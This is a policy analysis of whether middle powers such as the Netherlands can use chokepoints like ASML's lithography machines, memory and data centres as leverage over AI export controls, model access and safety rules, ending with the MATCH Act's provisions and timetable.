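# Middle Powers' Chips and Compute as Leverage over Frontier AI Rules

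## How chips and compute could buy influence over AI rules

In debates about artificial intelligence, a middle power is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China across the whole field. Chatham House, a London policy institute, adds that these countries cannot win the AI race but still want to influence how others develop, use and govern the technology. Some of them make things the two leaders need. A Dutch company is the only one that sells the most advanced chip-printing machines. South Korean firms lead in the memory that AI chips require, and Japanese firms supply many of the materials and tools. France, the United Kingdom and the Gulf states have less of the chip industry, but they are paying for large AI data centres at home or attracting others to pay for them.

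Many officials and analysts hope that countries can use these holdings to gain a say over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether they could. The MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking tools to China, or impose those limits on them, was unresolved.

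### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. Engineers first design it in specialised software, a market that American companies dominate. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, the main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

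Next, the factory prints the design onto silicon with a lithography machine. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the machine projects light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. A light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, hardens or softens where the light lands. The factory washes off the soft parts, etches the exposed silicon, strips the remaining resist, and repeats the process for the next layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and can produce chips of the generations labelled 40 down to 7 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and serve the 5-nanometre generation and below. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine, and its only competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon of Japan.

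ASML's Dutch monopoly on EUV machines depends in turn on American and German suppliers. EUV light is made by a laser that hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build that light source, working with the German laser-maker Trumpf. Zeiss, also German, has a monopoly on the mirrors. ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

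Japanese companies are leading suppliers of photoresist and wafers. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then puts each wafer through lithography and many other treatments, many of them on American machines such as those of Lam Research. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, which gives Taiwan the most concentrated position in the chain. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence against China, so its dealings with Washington are a poor guide to what other countries can expect.

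AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside them that supply data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit, and TSMC also does much of that work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks processors, memory and packaging as separate inputs because growing spending on AI chips has strained the supply of semiconductors.

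The last step is the data centre, which needs land, a grid connection, cooling and a great deal of money. Here American companies lead by a wide margin. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. (Compute is the usual shorthand for the computing power that trains and runs AI models.)

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the full AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It distinguishes positions a country holds because a firm is headquartered there from those it holds because a factory is located there, and a country's count often differs between the two. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam holds one through its firms and four on its soil. Neither connection gives the government control by itself. To use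 a company's market position in bargaining, the government needs a legal means of stopping a sale, usually an export licence, and a company that will comply.

### Who holds the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026) gives the most recent primary estimate. Based on customs records, it puts 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other countries have the remaining 18 percent or so.

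A higher figure of 90 percent circulates more widely. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, gives this as the share of the computing power needed for frontier AI held by the United States and China. Its source is an older count by Epoch AI, which found about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. The 90 percent estimate measures large clusters while the 82 percent estimate follows chip shipments, so the gap between them doesn't show that the rest of the world is catching up. China's share is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimates of the chips smuggled there through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses any mix of chips as a number of Nvidia's H100 processors.

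*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the older shares, cautions that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. A government that wants its own share therefore tends to look for sovereign compute, meaning data centres on its soil over which it has some control or guaranteed use. By mid-2026 CNAS counted 184 government-backed projects for AI infrastructure, models or data across 67 countries, in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Over three-fifths of the projects that CNAS examined for foreign involvement disclose a foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those cases at least one partner is American. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only "shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another."

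The best argument that hosting data centres gives a country influence is that the United States may not be able to host enough of them itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP, but grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition at home increasingly hold them back. The Gulf states are offering these companies energy and capital. If the companies run short of electricity at home, a country with electricity to spare has something to sell them. How much money and political influence it can get in return depends on how many other countries are offering the same.

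### What a gigawatt buys

Governments tend to announce data centres in megawatts or gigawatts, and companies in numbers of chips. Epoch AI's database of AI clusters makes it possible to convert between the two. It lists a planned site of 500,000 Nvidia GB200 processors at a calculated 1,201 megawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts per processor, and another of 131,072 Nvidia B200s at 262 megawatts, or 2.0 kilowatts each. These figures cover each chip and the servers, networks and cooling around it. One gigawatt therefore runs roughly 416,000 GB200s or 500,000 B200s, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

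In either case that is about a million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt campus running today would have around 6 percent of the total, a large share for one site. But according to the same report, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a campus that opens in 2028 or 2030 will have a much smaller share.

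Converting between chips and megawatts is also a quick way to check announcements. The French company Sesterce said it would fit 500,000 processors into 600 megawatts by 2028, which allows 1.2 kilowatts for each, about half of what Blackwell chips need. Epoch AI noticed the mismatch and relied on the megawatts instead of the chip count. Power per chip will probably rise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips and need nine gigawatts, or 4.5 kilowatts per chip, so megawatts are the safer unit for comparing sites planned that far ahead.

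### Three kinds of rules

"AI rules" covers at least three different things, and a country's assets may matter for one and be irrelevant to another.

Export controls determine who may buy chips and the machines that make them. The United States writes the most important ones, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and asks its allies to adopt similar ones. A middle power may want looser controls so that its companies can keep selling to China, an assurance that its own data centres will get their chips, or a role in drafting the rules.

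Terms of access determine which foreigners may use the most capable models. These terms were a commercial matter between AI companies and their customers until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity* that the producing state grants access as a privilege and can withdraw it within days, even from users in allied countries.

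Safety obligations, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious incidents, fall on developers. Unlike the other two, these are rules a middle power can write on its own authority, at least for products sold in its territory. Whether a company in California complies depends on how much it wants access to that market, and possibly on whether the US government objects.

Middle powers would have to negotiate with the US government over export controls, but mainly with companies over safety obligations. Lithography machines are directly relevant to talks about export controls on those machines, but linking them to safety testing in San Francisco takes a good deal of diplomacy. Much of the optimism about compute overlooks the need to make this link. CNAS (2025), for example, asserts that the country leading in the worldwide deployment of compute "will wield critical leverage over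 the rules and norms governing its use." The claim refers to the United States, which designs most of the chips and whose companies own most of the data centres. It is much less clear that it applies to a country that provides the land and the electricity.

### Weaponized interdependence

The theory behind most of this discussion is "weaponized interdependence", which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in a 2019 article in *International Security*. They argued that global networks in finance, data and manufacturing tend to grow around a few hubs, so states depend on each other less evenly than economists had often assumed. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service through which banks arrange international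 payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the United States and Europe. In their account, a state needs laws and agencies able to use the hub, as well as the hub itself on its territory.

Farrell and Newman mostly explained how great powers coerce others. The middle-power version of their argument concerns whether a smaller state that hosts a hub can coerce a larger one.

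Dylan distinguishes two strategies that governments pursue in response. The first is autonomy, in which a country builds its own data centres and trains its own models so that nobody can cut it off. However, homemade models lag behind the leaders, and the government ends up depending on foreign hardware and maintenance instead of foreign AI services. The second is indispensability, in which a country secures a place in the supply chain that others cannot do without and relies on their fear of losing it. By Dylan's criteria, a chokepoint has few substitutes, has high barriers to entry and is difficult to innovate around.

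Self-sufficiency and influence compete for the same money. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that attempting complete self-sufficiency may make a country more resilient but leaves it with fewer chances to build influence. It also advises any country that controls a chokepoint to hold it in reserve as a deterrent within an alliance rather than use it routinely. That seems sensible, though a deterrent works only if the other side believes that somebody might use it.

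### How US rules apply to goods made abroad

Two American rules can apply to Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, alongside Dutch and Taiwanese law. These rules are the main reason why owning a factory gives a country less bargaining power than it seems to.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US export rules if its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations. Controlled content means the American parts, software and technology that would need a US licence if shipped separately to the same buyer. ASML's machines had been exempt because their American share was below 25 percent, according to the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips (2023). But BIS can lower the threshold for particular goods, and in October 2023 it set it at zero for a class of DUV lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, so any controlled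 American content brought those machines under US rules.

A government could escape the zero threshold and regain its jurisdiction by adopting the controls Washington wanted. Dylan notes that the American claim over those machines lapsed when the Dutch government adopted matching controls in September 2024.

The foreign direct product rule concerns how a product is made, and it can apply to goods with no American parts in them. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* work in steps:

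1. Did the maker produce the item directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology? Most advanced chip factories use American design software or American tools somewhere, so the answer for an advanced chip is nearly always yes.
2. Is the item of a listed type, and is it going to a listed place, buyer or use? There are several foreign direct product rules, and BIS publishes a table that sorts them by input, product and destination.
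3. If so, the item is subject to US rules. The seller then has to check whether this particular sale needs a licence. Some do not, and others qualify for an exception.

The United States has extended the rule repeatedly. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions aimed at chipmaking equipment. The version for advanced AI chips applies to sales anywhere in the world, and it survived the latest overhaul, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Paris or Abu Dhabi is therefore under American jurisdiction at every stage.

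The November rule also directly affects countries that host data centres. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 300 Blackwell processors, less than a thousandth of the number in a gigawatt campus. No de minimis allowance applies. The rule gives the US considerable influence over which customers a data centre can serve, even though the host government controls planning permission.

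### When an asset gives leverage

Leverage, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to change another state's decision because that state fears losing something you control. From interviews with former American and Dutch officials about the controls on ASML, Dylan derives three conditions that a middle power must meet:

1. It controls a chokepoint asset that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
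2. Losing access to the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, at least for a relevant period.

The condition about replacement depends partly on time. An asset that a rival needs ten years to copy is useful in a two-year dispute but worth little in a twenty-year one. The condition about cost is harder to meet than it sounds, because a country that halts its exports also halts its own company's income. Dylan distinguishes two forms of escalation. The leading power can retaliate within the same supply chain, for example by withholding American components from ASML, or it can retaliate through finance or security. Most of the countries in question depend on the United States for at least one of those.

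Data centres do badly on this test, at least on paper. An American company can usually build elsewhere, the host has already sunk its money into the site, and the next shipment of chips needs Washington's approval. Memory and lithography are harder to replace, but they face much the same difficulty with escalation.

The conditions may be too strict. They come from a single negotiation and describe a threat to cut off supply, but much diplomatic influence comes from offers. A Gulf state that promises to invest billions in American AI companies does not need to be able to survive a trade war to get something in return. Several countries might also meet the conditions together where none could alone. The conditions are therefore more useful as a guide to when a threat is credible than as a complete account of influence.

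Showing that a country used its chips or compute to shape a rule requires establishing what the country held, what it asked for, what it obtained, and whether it would have obtained the same thing anyway. More claims fail on the second point than one might expect, because governments often speak of influence in general without naming a rule they want changed. The fourth point is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun the negotiation. The best available evidence is the testimony of the officials who made the decision, the order of events, and the treatment of countries that wanted the same thing but had nothing to bargain with.

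The AI Diffusion Rule shows how easy it is to overlook the fourth question. The Biden administration issued this worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, in its last days. Allies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The protests came before the reversal, but the American chip industry had also protested, and the new president had his own views on the subject. The reversal alone is therefore very weak evidence that any foreign government's chips or data centres influenced the decision.

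## The Netherlands and ASML, 2019 to 2025

If any chokepoint gives a middle power leverage, ASML should. From 2018, American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop the company from selling its more advanced machines to China, and by the end of 2025 the Dutch had agreed to most of what Washington wanted. Analysts disagree about whether hosting ASML got the Netherlands better terms.

### Why nobody can replace ASML

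A common measure of market concentration adds the squares of every firm's percentage share, so a market with a single seller scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives EUV lithography a score of about 10,000, compared with 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, which three companies share, and 2,030 for chip-design software. ASML also accounts for 90 percent of shipments in immersion DUV, the older method, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

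Copying ASML's machines takes more than money. Each EUV light source has over 450,000 components, according to Dylan in the chokepoint study that supplied the three conditions for leverage. ASML posts engineers in customers' factories, where they learn some of the work, such as rewiring the nozzle of the light source, only by doing it. The best-known alternative is nanoimprint, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. Canon has worked on it for years but hasn't found a way to stop the stamps from degrading.

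ASML owes its monopoly partly to decisions in the United States. In 1996 Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss had a European consortium, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, while ASML received a licence to make EUV machines. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

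On paper, ASML is now firmly Dutch. According to its *2025 Tax Report*, 53 percent of its employees and 70 percent of its research staff work in the Netherlands, and the Dutch company owns 95 percent of the patents. But its machines depend on the light source from San Diego, the German mirrors, the Energy Department's licence, and tools for finding wafer defects that another subsidiary develops in San Jose. Less than one percent of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe, as Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. The patents would help the Dutch government in a lawsuit, but in a trade war it would matter more that an EUV machine is useless without a light source from California.

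### The EUV block

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an export-control agreement whose members, including the United States, the Netherlands and Russia, keep a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2014 the members took immersion DUV machines off the list because the technology was ageing. EUV machines stayed on the list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell them to China.

The Dutch government granted ASML a licence to export EUV machines to China in 2018, and American officials began lobbying against it the same year, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. Casteels writes that the government withdrew the licence in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. According to van Veen's Leiden master's thesis, *Small state influence in high stakes games* (2024), the licence instead expired in June 2019, and the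 government neither approved nor refused ASML's application for a new one. Either way, China got no EUV machines.

Dutch security concerns also counted against the sale. In October 2020 the defence ministry advised against it, arguing that two EUV machines would help China build an independent chip industry and speed up its work on military AI, including target recognition and autonomous systems. In the same advice, the ministry noted that the United States, which it called the most important strategic security partner, had urgently asked for a refusal. It is therefore hard to say what the Dutch would have done without American pressure, though the government had been willing to license the sale two years earlier.

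The Dutch may have received an assurance in return. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the LeidenAsiaCentre, says in IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* that the agreement included not having to restrict the older DUV machines, because those machines could not make the most advanced chips. If she is right, the assurance lasted about four years.

### The American controls of October 2022

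On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of advanced chipmaking equipment in which American companies had no foreign competitor. It then asked its allies to follow. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in early 2023, identifies two American aims. Washington wanted Dutch and Japanese companies not to "backfill", meaning to develop replacements for the American tools China could no longer buy. It also wanted both countries to stop selling China their advanced lithography machines.

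By CSIS's account, the United States badly needed Dutch cooperation. CSIS estimated that China would take decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In that case, American companies would have lost a large market for nothing, and their new competitors might have taken business from them elsewhere.

Dutch ministers talked as though they knew they had leverage. In November 2022 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the United States could not simply impose its controls on the Netherlands, "Because the Americans need us too." The economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, warned against restricting trade with China indiscriminately. Prime Minister Mark Rutte was more careful. In January 2023, eleven months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he spoke of the self-confidence that came with being a global player in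 chips, but also of how vital the American military was to Europe.

### The January 2023 deal and the overlay thresholds

President Biden raised immersion DUV with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word, since the governments still had details to settle. The governments never published the deal, probably hoping that silence would make Chinese retaliation less likely. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't compare what the Dutch promised with what they later did.

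In March 2023 Schreinemacher told parliament that new controls were coming. The government had also proposed them to the Wassenaar members, but it expected Russia to block them there. It therefore went ahead under EU rules that let a member state act alone on grounds of public security. It issued the controls in June, and ASML needed the new licences from September.

All immersion machines use the same 193-nanometre light, so the Dutch rules separated better machines from worse ones by "overlay". This measures how far out of line a machine may print a new pattern over the one already on the wafer, and a lower figure is better. Overlay matters because 193-nanometre light is too coarse to print the finest features in one pass. A factory can print them by splitting a layer into several passes, a method called multipatterning, but only if the passes line up.

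| Rule | Overlay | ASML machines covered | Who licensed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, June 2023 | 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, the best immersion models | The Netherlands |
| American, October 2023 | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | Mid-range models, including NXT:1970i and 1980i, if bound for advanced chip production | The United States |
| Dutch, September 2024 | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | The same mid-range models | The Netherlands |

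The second band mattered because Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC had learned to use multipatterning to make advanced chips on the mid-range machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that these companies would eventually reach the 3-nanometre generation this way, but with so many defective chips that it would make no economic sense.

### The rush of late 2023 and its aftermath

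In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping machines controlled under the June rules to China until January 2024. Chinese customers bought as many as they could. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of immersion DUV sales from 26 to 45 percent.

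Washington responded in October 2023 by using the zero threshold for American content to claim jurisdiction over the mid-range machines. Dutch members of parliament asked what was left of the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to satisfy two licensing systems. In November the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, also complained directly to Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, about the shipments. The Dutch government revoked licences for the 2050i and 2100i in January 2024.

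In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the American controls on a range of ASML machines, with much of the American wording. The machines needed a licence as before, but now from The Hague. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* describes the change as one of oversight more than substance, and ASML expected it to have no effect on earnings. In December the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines that companies re-exported from third countries. From 1 April 2025 the Dutch added certain measuring and inspection equipment for advanced chip factories to their own control list.

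The Dutch resisted American pressure longest over servicing. Chip machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and ASML has the tools and know-how. American officials wanted the company to end service contracts for machines it had already sold to China, which could have shut down some factories there within weeks or months. The Dutch kept servicing legal but required licences, which officials consider case by case. According to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*, Fouquet argued that if ASML stopped visiting the machines, it would no longer know where they were or what Chinese companies were doing with them. AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) objected that ASML was still selling to Chinese customers and servicing their machines in April 2026.

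### What the officials remember

Dylan's study is the most direct attempt to find out whether ASML affected American decisions. He signs it with only his first name, but his biography matches the one for Dylan Rogers, a former senior policy adviser at the UK AI Security Institute, in the Kennedy Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26*. He called the study a preview of a longer paper, which had apparently not come out by early December 2026.

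He interviewed senior former officials from both governments who had worked on the negotiations. He coded their answers on whether the Dutch would have controlled immersion DUV on the same timetable without American pressure. He also recorded the sources of Dutch leverage and the reasons for American restraint that they named. He does not say how many interviews he did, but there were probably not many, since he spent only a few weeks on the project.

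According to the interviews, the Netherlands would not have acted without American pressure. "The Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to," one former American official said. But Dylan found three pieces of evidence that the Dutch had some influence over how and when they gave way.

One factor was the American controls of October 2022. The Dutch had complained that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. The controls dealt with that complaint and cost American companies sales, Lam Research most of all. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge, said publicly that allies wanted the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the controls a "down payment". A former official described them to Dylan as a bet on getting the Dutch to agree quickly.

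Another was the five-month delay between the deal and the Dutch rules, after which ASML went on shipping for months. The third was that the United States did not claim authority over ASML's mid-range machines until October 2023. That claim may even have suited the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had forced it to act.

Most of this looks weaker on inspection. American officials would not have restricted their own companies unless they had expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking, so the "down payment" was mostly something they wanted to do anyway. According to Dylan's interviewees, the two governments had agreed the whole timetable in advance, so the five months were not a concession. The Dutch did license more shipments than the Americans had expected, but they revoked some of those licences soon after Washington found out. ASML's sales volume surprised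 the Dutch government too, so at least part of the extra trade came from the company exploiting a loophole rather than the state using its bargaining power.

The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start to control ASML's exports without Dutch consent. One official said that applying it would have been very easy and that they "just chose not to", and another called it a "pistol on the table". Asked why they had held back, the former American officials mostly talked about alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Biden had promised to repair alliances, and his staff believed in persuading allies rather than coercing them. Several of the officials now thought they should have moved faster.

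They did have one worry that is close to leverage. If Washington used the rule too freely, allies might "design out" American parts, and the rule would no longer apply to them. This helps to reconcile Dylan's interviews with the CSIS analysis, which treated Dutch cooperation as essential. The United States could force the Dutch to comply as long as their machines contained American technology, but it needed their willing cooperation to be sure that they would not become an alternative supplier over ten or twenty years.

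### How far to trust the interviews

Officials were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, after seeing how they turned out. A former official may be more comfortable saying that he respected an ally than that he feared one. Dylan reports that nobody gave retaliation as a reason, but not that he asked each official directly and they ruled it out, so this is weaker evidence than a denial. He also interviewed few people, and one or two more interviews could change the findings. The January 2023 deal is still secret, so nobody can check the claim about the timetable against the text.

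Dylan defends studying a single case by arguing that ASML is the "most likely" chokepoint, so if it gives little leverage, lesser ones should give less. The reasoning is sound if ASML is the best case. It is by market share, but its machines also contain a lot of American technology, which made the foreign direct product rule such a strong threat. A less dominant supplier with fewer American parts might do better. Interviews about the Biden administration also reveal little about an administration that cares less about alliances. If Dutch gains came from American goodwill, they were always likely to be temporary.

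Grimberg (2026), who works for the Royal Netherlands Air and Space Force, reaches a more favourable verdict in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition*, arguing that the Dutch kept control over their own decisions. His best evidence is that in September 2024 The Hague took back the licensing and refused a blanket ban on servicing. He also credits the government's close work with ASML, whose technical knowledge helped prepare ministers for meetings abroad. Dylan's interviewees agreed on that point, and one praised a "small but smart" group of Dutch officials who could argue the details with the Americans.

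But Grimberg's account undercuts his conclusion. He writes that the mere prospect of the foreign direct product rule was enough to make the Dutch introduce national controls, and that it "appears evident" that the threat drove their later decisions too. A government that adopts another country's rules so it can keep administering them retains some useful discretion over individual licences, but it has not changed the other country's position.

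### Applying the three conditions

ASML easily meets the condition that the leading power cannot replace the asset, but it is less clear whether a cut-off would hurt the United States more than the Netherlands. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Its *Strategic report* gives 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, up 15.6 percent, which implies sales of about €28 billion in 2024, so its spending on suppliers was equal to more than half of its sales. A halt to EUV exports would therefore hurt businesses well beyond ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven. It would also hurt American chip designers, whose best processors all depend on EUV machines, and they might lose more in absolute terms. Dylan calls such a move "mutually assured destruction at best". This may be too harsh on the Dutch position, since nuclear powers also deter each other with the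 threat of mutual destruction.

ASML's sales to China indicate what the Dutch stood to lose by agreeing with Washington. China took 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV machines by sales in 2024. It accounted for 36 percent of the company's total revenue that year and 33 percent in 2025, or more than €10 billion a year, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). These shares are higher than in 2022, before the Dutch controls. Some of the increase was stockpiling, but the controls still left ASML with a large Chinese business, which gave the Dutch government good commercial reasons to protect it and avoid a wider fight.

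The Netherlands fails the third condition, withstanding escalation, because it depends on the United States for ASML's light sources and for its own defence. One of Dylan's interviewees said that using ASML as a weapon would take an appetite for risk that the Dutch had not yet shown. Another found it hard to imagine the Dutch coming out ahead in a cycle of retaliation. Other European governments could have shared the risk, and Schreinemacher wanted to act with the EU, or at least with France and Germany. But export licensing is largely a national power, and the United States preferred to deal with one government at a time.

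### Whether the Dutch asked for anything on AI

Schreinemacher's March 2023 letter gave three aims for the controls: to keep Dutch products out of undesirable military uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Elsewhere, ministers asked that the controls not worsen the global chip shortage or disrupt the supply of simpler chips for cars and refrigerators. They wanted narrow rules that named no country, and later they wanted their licensing authority back. All of these requests concern ASML's trade or the security case for limiting it.

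AI came up in the talks only as a reason for restricting China. Neither van Veen nor Grimberg nor Dylan records a Dutch request for a say in American AI policy, for guaranteed access to frontier models, or for safety obligations on the companies that build them. That is not surprising. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the American controls, and foreign access to the best models did not become a government concern until June 2026. The officials dealt with trade and security, and they were negotiating over which machines ASML could sell.

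The Dutch case is a fair test of leverage over export controls, where the Netherlands won some delay, the right to issue its own licences and the survival of ASML's servicing business. It provides no evidence on whether ASML would have given the Netherlands influence over the other two kinds of rules, because the Dutch never tried to use it for that. They could have offered cooperation on China in exchange for something on AI, which would have been far less risky than threatening to withhold machines. By the end of 2025 they had already given most of that cooperation. They could still offer to end servicing and sales of the remaining DUV machines, both of which the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would oblige them to give up within 150 days.

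## Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains, while it was fighting the MATCH Act. The government hoped that joining would show Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). That had not worked by 7 December 2026. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, and a vote was due later that month.

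### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025. Its founding declaration is a short statement of political intent. Signatories agree to cooperate across the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, to look for joint investments, and to keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern", which in practice mostly means China. The declaration does not guarantee anyone a supply of chips or place safety obligations on AI developers. Members get closer contact with American officials and companies, and perhaps some goodwill.

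Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were early signatories. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The Netherlands attended the launch but held off signing for six months.

Signing Pax Silica gave the Netherlands no legal protection from the MATCH Act. As introduced, the bill applies to any "allied supplier country", meaning one that makes the relevant equipment and is not a country of concern. Pax Silica does not appear in the text. Japan signed well before the Netherlands, and the bill treats Japanese and Dutch toolmakers the same way.

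### Which machines and factories the bill covers

Members of the US House and Senate introduced versions of the bill in April 2026. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, found the two versions identical in substance, though the Senate's put more emphasis on "positive incentives" for allies. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), imposes two kinds of control.

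One control applies to types of equipment, anywhere in a country of concern. Sellers would need a licence, and the licensing agency would have a policy of refusing it. The equipment list includes every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay", so the overlay limits in the Dutch rules would no longer matter. It also includes several etching and deposition tools, among them those that make the vertical connections through stacked chips. Most other controlled chipmaking tools are presumed to belong on the list unless the agencies decide otherwise. Beyond that, the test is whether any country of concern already makes a comparable product in high volume.

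The other control applies to particular factories and covers almost any tool. A "covered facility" is a plant in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, or any plant linked to certain companies. The bill names Huawei and Hua Hong, and includes the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law. It also includes every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, along with subsidiaries, joint ventures and research partners. The control applies to these companies regardless of how advanced the chips are, so it would cover an SMIC plant making simple chips for washing machines.

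Factories in China that foreign companies already own and operate are exempt, unless they fall under the provisions on linked companies. The exemption, which was in the text from the start, protects the existing Chinese plants of South Korean memory makers, among others.

The most contentious provision in the April text requires a licence, again with a policy of refusal, for servicing any applicable tool in a covered factory. The text defines servicing to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance, whether in person or remote. The Dutch government would have to refuse these licences instead of considering each case.

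### The 150-day deadline

The bill gives American agencies a timetable that begins on the day it becomes law:

1. The agencies immediately begin talks with allied governments, asking them to adopt the same controls.
2. Within 60 days they send Congress a list of the equipment and factories covered.
3. Within 90 days they report which allies have not yet acted, and assess what incentives might persuade them.
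4. By day 150 they either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the controls or name those that have not.
5. For the countries they name, they impose the controls themselves.

They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agree and an ally is taking concrete steps to comply. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the Dutch would have until 30 May 2027, or until 28 August with the extension.

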